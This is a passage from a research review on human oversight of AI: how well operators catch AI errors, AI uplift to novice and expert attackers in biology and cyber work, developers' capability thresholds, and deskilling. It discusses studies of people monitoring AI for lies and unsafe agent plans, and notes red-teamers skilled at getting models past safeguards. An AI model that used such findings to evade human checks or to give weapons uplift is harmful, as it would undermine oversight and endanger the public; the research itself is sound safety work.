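Most of these experiments used invented cases, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied errors that a system made in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Software estimates the risk to the child from official records and shows the screeners a score. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores.

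The researchers calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the screeners saw. Screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they must have been responding to something else about the cases.

This is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch an AI's errors in ordinary work, because the screeners were making real decisions and the researchers had not invented the errors. The corrected score is what the software should have displayed, but it is still only an estimate of risk and doesn't show whether a particular child was in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether experienced screeners caught more of the errors than new screeners did.

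The screeners could have recognised many of the errors because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. If a caller described a serious injury and the software showed a low score, a screener had reason to doubt the score without knowing how the software worked. An equally experienced screener who saw only the score could not have told that it was wrong.

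## Does AI give more dangerous help to novices or to experts?

The expertise that helps a well-meaning operator catch an AI's mistakes can also help a malicious one correct them. Experts can ask better questions, too, and are better able to carry out correct instructions. But there are many more novices, and if a lack of knowledge is all that stops some of them from doing harm, an AI that supplies it could create many new attackers.

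Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. It can be large for an individual and small in total, or the reverse. For example, if 10,000 untrained people and 20 specialists all attempt the same kind of attack, a small uplift to each untrained person could add up to more than a large uplift to each specialist.

| | Untrained people | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,000 | 20 |
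| Each person's chance of success without AI | 0.001% | 1% |
| Each person's chance of success with AI | 0.005% | 2% |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, the AI helps each specialist far more than each untrained person, raising the specialist's chance of success by one percentage point. But it adds twice as many expected attacks among the untrained people (0.4 against 0.2). Nobody knows the real numbers, and specialists might also cause much more damage when they succeed.

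### Novices in a real laboratory

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) explains as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much the best models of the time helped novices with laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

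The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

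The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .76).

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = .059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger and statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

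The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' work was also easier than a real attacker's in some ways. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

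### Why the models helped so little

Part of the difficulty was that some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like.

The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

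Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts of these conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice.

A novice who means harm catches few of the AI's mistakes and wastes time on the rest, which protects other people. This protection weakens as the AI makes fewer mistakes. An expert could discard more of an unreliable model's bad advice, so better models might narrow the gap between what novices and experts can do.

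In the trial, participants with more biology experience did not gain detectably more or less from AI when growing cells. But all the participants were novices, so this result provides little evidence about whether AI would help trained biologists more or less than novices.

### Novices with AI and experts without it

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments answered difficult questions or completed programming tasks related to biology. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

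Experts, working without AI, had answered four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On one of these, a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

This study and the laboratory trial used models from the same generation, both including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. A person can pass a written test by copying correct answers without understanding them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and the best model working alone often outscored novices using AI. In a laboratory, a person still has to turn the answer into physical work.

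Zhang's participants were novices at biology, but some had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, and the group included professional red-teamers, who look for ways to make models misbehave. This may help explain why 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. A malicious user with little domain expertise could still be skilled at getting a model to answer.

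### What experts gain

Neither study tested experts with AI, so neither can show whether novices or experts gain more from it. When a novice with AI outscores an expert without it, the novice has gained a lot, but the expert might have gained just as much with it.

The reverse-engineering experiment by Basque's team gave AI to both novices and experts. Novices seemed to understand programs faster with it, while experts gained little on average. Attackers also use reverse engineering, so this is some evidence that AI helps novices more than experts with computer attacks. But the experiment was small and did not include attacking a real system.

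Anthropic's assessments of its own models suggest that experts can gain too. *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model could provide specific information about known biological and chemical weapons that might save even experts substantial time. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It was less sure about novices and, according to the newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could misuse the model.

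Skilled people have also tried to use AI for worrying research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in a September 2026 threat report of scientists using Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were involved.

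Five cases cannot show that experts are the greater danger. A scientist's long project may be easier to notice than a novice's single question, and a company is more likely to publish a case that looks serious. It can also be hard to tell a weapons project from legitimate research on a dangerous disease, since both may require the same experiments. Still, the report shows that developers need to plan for experts as well as novices.

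### The attackers that safety frameworks describe

AI developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds specify whom the model would have to help. The table compares the biological and chemical thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

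| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
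| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |

None of these describes a complete beginner. OpenAI's novice has some relevant training. Anthropic's well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and the question for that team is whether AI can replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. Google's wording refers to resources rather than skill, so it could cover a brilliant chemist with little money or a group with some money but no chemist.

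The frameworks also measure uplift from different starting points. Google's baseline is having no generative AI, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what the team would otherwise have. The same help to the same person might therefore count as significant uplift by one company's standard and less by another's.

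A threshold that names only a type of actor, such as novices, doesn't specify how many of them a model must help to cross it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The difference is very large when millions of people have a basic technical background.

Google's and OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker's skill. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. If a model can carry out the whole attack, the person's technical skill may matter less than their choice of target. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes both lowering the barriers to entry and increasing the impact of attacks. The first mainly concerns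 novices, while the second could apply to experts. OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the Critical level, which is above High.

Anthropic has changed its description of the skilled attacker. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic (2026) says it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the old version covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one counts only help that replaces scarce specialists. If he is right, a model could save a trained team years of work without crossing the threshold, as long as the team still needed its specialist.

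In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. It made the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background but fell short of replacing rare experts. It held that view "with some uncertainty". In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

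*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement protects better against a malicious novice, who would struggle to pass as a research organisation, than against a malicious scientist who already works at one.

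### Which operator is the cautious assumption?

A hospital that assumes a specialist will check its AI's work will overestimate how many errors are caught if a resident does the checking. It is usually more cautious to assume a less skilled operator when the concern is catching errors, but a more skilled one may be the cautious assumption when the concern is deliberate misuse. A developer who tests a model only with novices could conclude that it is safe because the novices failed to notice mistakes that a trained biologist would have corrected.

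If capable experts fail at a dangerous task with an unrestricted model and plenty of time, novices with the same model will probably fail too. A failure by novices is much weaker evidence that experts would fail.

But tests with experts can also underestimate uplift. An expert who can already do every step gains little from a model that explains the one step a novice is missing. Developers need to test with experts to learn the worst that someone could do with a model, and with novices to learn how many more people could do it.

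## How much does the operator matter when the AI is usually right?

As an AI becomes more accurate, its operator has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. An operator who improves the results of an unreliable AI can therefore worsen those of a reliable one. The catch rate, the harmful override rate and the AI error rate are enough to calculate when this happens.

### The team-error formula

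Call the AI error rate e, the catch rate c and the harmful override rate h. The team can reach a wrong result in two ways. The AI may be wrong and the operator may fail to correct it, which happens on a share e(1 − c) of all decisions. Or the AI may be right and the operator may still end with a wrong result, which happens on a share (1 − e)h. Adding the two gives:

team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

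An AI working alone has an error rate of e. The operator removes e·c of those errors and adds (1 − e)·h new ones, so the team does better than the AI alone only if:

e·c > (1 − e)·h

Rearranging this gives the break-even AI error rate:

e > h / (c + h)

Suppose an operator catches 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers. She breaks even when the AI is wrong on 20% of decisions. If it is wrong on 30 of every 100, she corrects 12 errors and spoils 7 correct answers, so she helps. If it is wrong on only 10, she corrects 4 and spoils 9, and the AI would be more accurate without her.

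### Mammography readers at two error rates

Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment gives both rates for readers with different amounts of experience. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main part of the experiment. The table shows the team error at that AI error rate and at a hypothetical 5%, assuming the readers' own rates stay the same.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
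|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Harmful override rate | 20.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Break-even AI error rate | 51% | 43% | 28% |
| Team error if the AI is wrong on 30% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 28.7% |
| Team error if the AI is wrong on 5% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 19.5% |

When the AI is wrong on 30% of mammograms, very experienced readers do slightly better than the AI alone and inexperienced readers do much worse. There were only five very experienced readers, so their 1.3-point advantage over the AI could easily be luck. Most of their 9.6-point advantage over the inexperienced readers comes from catching more errors.

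At 5%, every group does far worse than the AI alone, and the gap between the most and least experienced readers shrinks to about 4 points. Only about a third of that gap comes from experienced readers catching more of the AI's errors. The rest comes from their overriding its correct answers slightly less often.

In 1,000 mammograms, an AI with a 5% error rate would make 50 mistakes. The very experienced readers would correct about 23 of them but replace about 168 correct ratings with wrong ones. To make no more mistakes than the AI alone, they would have to replace at most 2.4% of its correct ratings with wrong ones, instead of 17.7%.

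These figures don't show that hospitals should let AI read mammograms alone. The 5% error rate is invented, and the experiment counted any rating in the wrong category as an error. A radiologist who changes a correct 4 (suspicious) to a 5 (highly suspicious) has made an error by this measure, but the patient needs a biopsy either way.

### Rare errors and serious errors

The calculation also assumes that the AI's error rate doesn't affect how operators behave, which is unlikely. People who seldom see an error may stop looking for one. In Anthropic's planted-error test, testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session, after many harmless prompts.

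People who learn that an AI is nearly always right may also overrule it less often when it is right. Suppose the very experienced readers' catch rate fell by half, to 23%, and their harmful override rate fell to 1%. If the AI's error rate were 5%, the team's would be 4.8%, slightly better than the AI alone. The readers would be far better operators by this measure, despite catching half as many errors.

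A better AI may also make different kinds of errors. If it stops making the obvious ones, the rest may be hard for people to spot too. In the same Anthropic test, people were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. But a generally reliable AI might occasionally make an absurd mistake that any specialist would notice. The mammography experiment can't show which is true of real AI errors, because the researchers invented the errors it used.

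The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. At a 5% AI error rate, the very experienced readers would add about seven errors for each one they corrected. They would still reduce total harm if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than about seven times as harmful as the ones they added. The inexperienced readers would have to correct errors that were, on average, more than about 19 times as harmful as the ones they added.

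For a coding agent, wrongly approving a command could be thousands of times worse than wrongly refusing one. A programmer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute, while one who approves a harmful command may lose a customer database. An operator who adds many small errors might therefore still be worth having if she also catches a few large ones.

The AI's error rate can also change with the circumstances. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a study that compared experienced endoscopists with software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. When the colon was fully inflated, the software's specificity (the share of polyp-free cases it correctly left unmarked) was 95.7%, compared with 86.7% for the endoscopists. When the colon was deflated, the software's specificity was 77.6% and the endoscopists' was 84.1%, though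 this second difference could be due to chance. An endoscopist who knows when the software is wrong more often could overrule it mainly in those conditions. An average error rate would not show the value of that experience with the tool.

Operators can affect the AI's error rate because they often supply its information. Bean and colleagues' participants left out important symptoms, and the models gave them worse answers than they gave researchers who supplied full descriptions. Clinicians' input matters too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared the diagnoses models made of published cases alone, with an expert's view of the case, and with a deliberately misleading view. A skilled operator may therefore leave fewer AI errors to catch.

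### Are human and AI errors independent?

Some arguments for human-AI teams rely on a more optimistic calculation. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to a benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour points out that an imperfect AI can still notice hazards that a person overlooks. For a researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%, Radpour multiplies the two rates to get a joint failure rate of 6%, far below the researcher's own rate.

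Multiplying the rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to miss the hazards the researcher misses than any others. If some hazards are hard for both to notice, the joint failure rate will be higher. With these miss rates it could be as high as 20%, in which case the AI would catch none of the hazards the researcher missed.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning and stays as alert with the AI as without it. But in Taib and colleagues' study, breast screening readers who worked with an AI became much worse at finding the cancers it missed. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to an AI, and calls this the most dangerous situation, but the 6% figure does not include this effect.

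*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human and AI errors overlap. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. Many of the questions resembled the work of supervising an AI, such as deciding whether a model had lied or whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Three people usually answered each question, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's. The table compares Anthropic's model Sonnet with groups that had no AI assistance.

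| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Group wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions and the groups on 62.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. The groups had not seen Sonnet's answers, so the errors overlapped because some questions were hard for both.

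The researchers also found that errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, where 0 means no association. If the errors in Radpour's example were correlated at 0.41, the joint failure rate would be about 13.5%, more than twice the 6% that multiplication gives.

People and Sonnet can still be a useful team with a correlation of 0.41. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the better answer would have given 78.0% accuracy. Pairing either model with people also worked better than pairing it with the other model, because the two models' mistakes were more similar to each other than to people's.

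The difficulty is knowing whether to choose the human's answer or the AI's. Shi and colleagues tested software that made this choice, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the software's choices were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

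### What happened when people saw the AI's answers

People might choose better if the AI helps them think through the question. Shi's team tried two ways to do this. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

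With Sonnet's suggestions, overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%). But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The groups corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors and overturned fewer of its correct answers, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Gemini's method had a similar effect, raising overall accuracy slightly, to 64.5%, but lowering it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong.

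With AI help, people became better at recognising safe plans and worse at recognising unsafe ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change, which matters most when the person is there to stop something dangerous. On questions about detailed plans that were unsafe, people judged 89.7% correctly without AI, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about whether a model had lied, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a person would prefer. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so deference to it doesn't explain these results. Sonnet's wrong answers may have come with better arguments, or people may have been prone to the same mistakes as Sonnet.

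The study does not prove that the assistance caused these changes. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and have no record showing that they assigned people at random. They also compared people's answers with ones the models had given separately, which were not always the advice people saw. On a set of factual questions, for instance, the model in the comparison could search the web but the assistant could not. Accuracy on those questions was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, which may reflect the assistant's lack of web search more than people's judgement.

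The participants were online workers, so specialists might have kept more of their correct answers. The questions were also unusually hard for AI, because the researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes and excluded any on which a test model scored 70% or more. On two of the excluded tasks, models already scored about 96%, so a perfect human partner could add only about four points.

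### When the AI outperforms doctors

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One reason, suggested by the formula, is that a more accurate AI leaves less to correct, and when a less accurate person disagrees with it, the person is usually the one who is wrong.

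Radpour cites this meta-analysis to support the claim that a team can outperform a person working alone. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the person improves on the AI. Toma and Yusupov describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI. Compared with working without AI, their accuracy was 25 points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, access to the AI would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than 37.5% of the time. An AI could therefore improve a person's work even if it was too unreliable to use alone.

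The experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them predate current language models. A newer example is the trial mentioned earlier, published in 2024, in which GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who had access to it. Toma and Yusupov report that it recruited 50 physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 residents. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The researchers scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

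Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was much better at the task than the physicians were, but having access to it barely improved their scores.

Harmful overrides are probably only part of the explanation. The physicians chose what to type into GPT-4 and how to use its reply, so some may have asked narrow questions and never seen the answer it would have given to the full case. Toma and Yusupov suggest that unfamiliarity with prompting and scepticism about the output both played a part. They also argue that written cases favour a language model, and that AI's advantage is greatest when a patient's symptoms resemble a textbook description.

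More recent results do not fit that last argument well. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system has a language model simulate a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their theories as results arrive. The table compares the system's results, reported in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), with those of generalist physicians.

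| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the very hard cases. The AI's lead was larger on the unusual cases (47 points) than on the typical ones (33 points), the opposite of what Toma and Yusupov's argument predicts.

The physicians' score probably depends a good deal on how researchers run the test. In the preprint of this work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians averaged only 20%. They were generalists, and a specialist in the right disease might have done much better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

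To improve on an AI with an error rate of 17%, a physician's catch rate would have to be nearly five times her harmful override rate. With an error rate of 5%, it would have to be 19 times as high. The very experienced mammography readers' catch rate was only about 2.6 times their harmful override rate. Microsoft compared physicians with the AI but did not test them as its operators, so its results do not show whether they could meet this standard.

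### Checking an answer and producing one

The physicians in Microsoft's comparison had to produce a diagnosis, whereas an operator has to check one, and a doctor may be able to check a diagnosis he couldn't have produced. Suppose a patient has had a fever for weeks and her doctor can't explain it. The AI suggests a rare infection he would never have thought of, but he remembers that the patient recently returned from a region where it occurs, and he knows which blood test would confirm it. If the test is negative, he has caught the AI's error on a case he couldn't solve himself.

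A physician who solves 36% of very hard cases might therefore catch far more than 36% of the AI's errors. She might also catch less than 36% if she does worse on those cases when working with the AI, as the breast screening readers did.

An AI's answer is easiest to check when the operator can test it, as a programmer can by running code or a doctor can by ordering a lab test. Without such a test, someone who lacks the knowledge to answer a question may be almost as poor at judging an answer. Toma and Yusupov describe a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students, who had not yet begun clinical training, made diagnoses with or without a language model. Accurate explanations from the model did not improve their diagnoses. Misleading ones reduced their accuracy from 21.9% to 9.2%, and 70.3% of their errors were the wrong answer the model had endorsed. The students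 seem to have known too little to benefit from good explanations or to reject bad ones.

Domain expertise can help an operator check an AI that is better at the task than she is, because it helps her choose the right test and recognise a surprising result. It also helps her notice evidence that the AI never received. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which an AI working only from text diagnosed patients better than doctors did. A doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is struggling to breathe or winces when she presses on his abdomen.

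Such evidence gives the doctor a reason to overrule the AI even if the AI is the better diagnostician. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County similarly had heard the caller's account, which the software did not have. A doctor who disagrees with the AI after reading the same text has a much weaker reason to overrule it. If the AI is right on 83% of such cases and she would be right on 36%, then when they disagree, the AI is more likely to be right than she is.

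## Can training or design make up for missing expertise, and does AI use erode it?

A person who can catch an AI's mistakes today may be worse at it after a year of relying on the AI. Losing an ability through lack of practice is called deskilling. Beginners who learn a job with AI may never acquire the ability at all. An employer could detect deskilling by testing the same people repeatedly and looking for falling scores. Beginners have no earlier score to fall from, so the employer would have to compare them with people who learned without AI.

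### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres' new software flagged possible adenomas on the video as the doctor worked. Doctors had it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

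Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop, such as a difference in patients between the two periods. If doctors tended to book higher-risk patients for days when they had the software, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

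The researchers told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But regression to the mean could produce the same pattern if chance had raised those centres' rates in the first three months, though it could not easily explain why the average across all four centres fell.

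*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting drop in polyp detection in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
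|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group's final detection rate is misleading evidence that it kept some of its improvement, because the endoscopists who found the most polyps performed a larger share of the final colonoscopies. Even if each endoscopist had kept their original detection rate, the group's rate would have risen to about 36%.

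The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones. Pedersen's team measured unaided performance after doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests that deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and been less likely to lose skill. Their results don't rule out a drop of up to about 5 percentage points. The inexperienced group's final colonoscopies came on average about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some deskilling.

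The loss of expertise may be easier to see over longer periods. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, one without AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Some lost skills are no longer needed. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says surgeons no longer need to open it for many of those complications. But as long as an AI makes mistakes, a doctor who checks its diagnoses needs enough diagnostic skill to recognise a wrong one.

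### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Most of the 52 participants had coded for at least four years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two Trio tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

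Participants who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to notice that an AI's code is wrong. Participants without AI had more practice at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The assistant also did not make people significantly faster.

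The people without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience, so experience did not ensure that someone would learn an unfamiliar library while using AI. The AI users in this experiment failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had. Similarly, Wiles's consultants completed data science tasks with ChatGPT without learning data science.

Some AI users did learn. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant.

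| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
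| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked how the code worked may have been keener learners to begin with, so telling less curious people to ask the same questions might not have the same effect.

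### Getting answers and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more without it. The AI group solved 71% of the last three and the control group 77%.

An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap (57% against 74%). The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), which the researchers interpret as a loss of persistence. But they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who could not do fractions could pass that test by using the AI. The larger experiment avoided this flaw by testing everyone without AI beforehand. Its skipping rates were closer (10% against 7%), and the difference could be due to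 chance.

About 61% of the AI users in the larger experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, though they may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, but the control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many of the AI users had practised very little. Those users also got little feedback, because the software showed the correct solution only after a wrong answer, and people who copied the AI's answers were seldom wrong. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so some of those who did badly may have been able to solve the problems but unwilling to try.

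Liu's team also had to trust people not to open another AI tool. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people who were told not to use AI used it anyway.

The people with the most to learn may rely on AI the most. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people logic puzzles and let some of them ask a simulated AI to reveal part of the solution. Those who asked on more than 40% of the puzzles later did worse without help than people of similar initial ability who had never asked, while those who asked less often did at least as well. When the AI revealed half of the solution, stronger participants tended to think for longer before asking and improved more, while weaker participants asked sooner and more often.

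### Medical trainees who learned from AI

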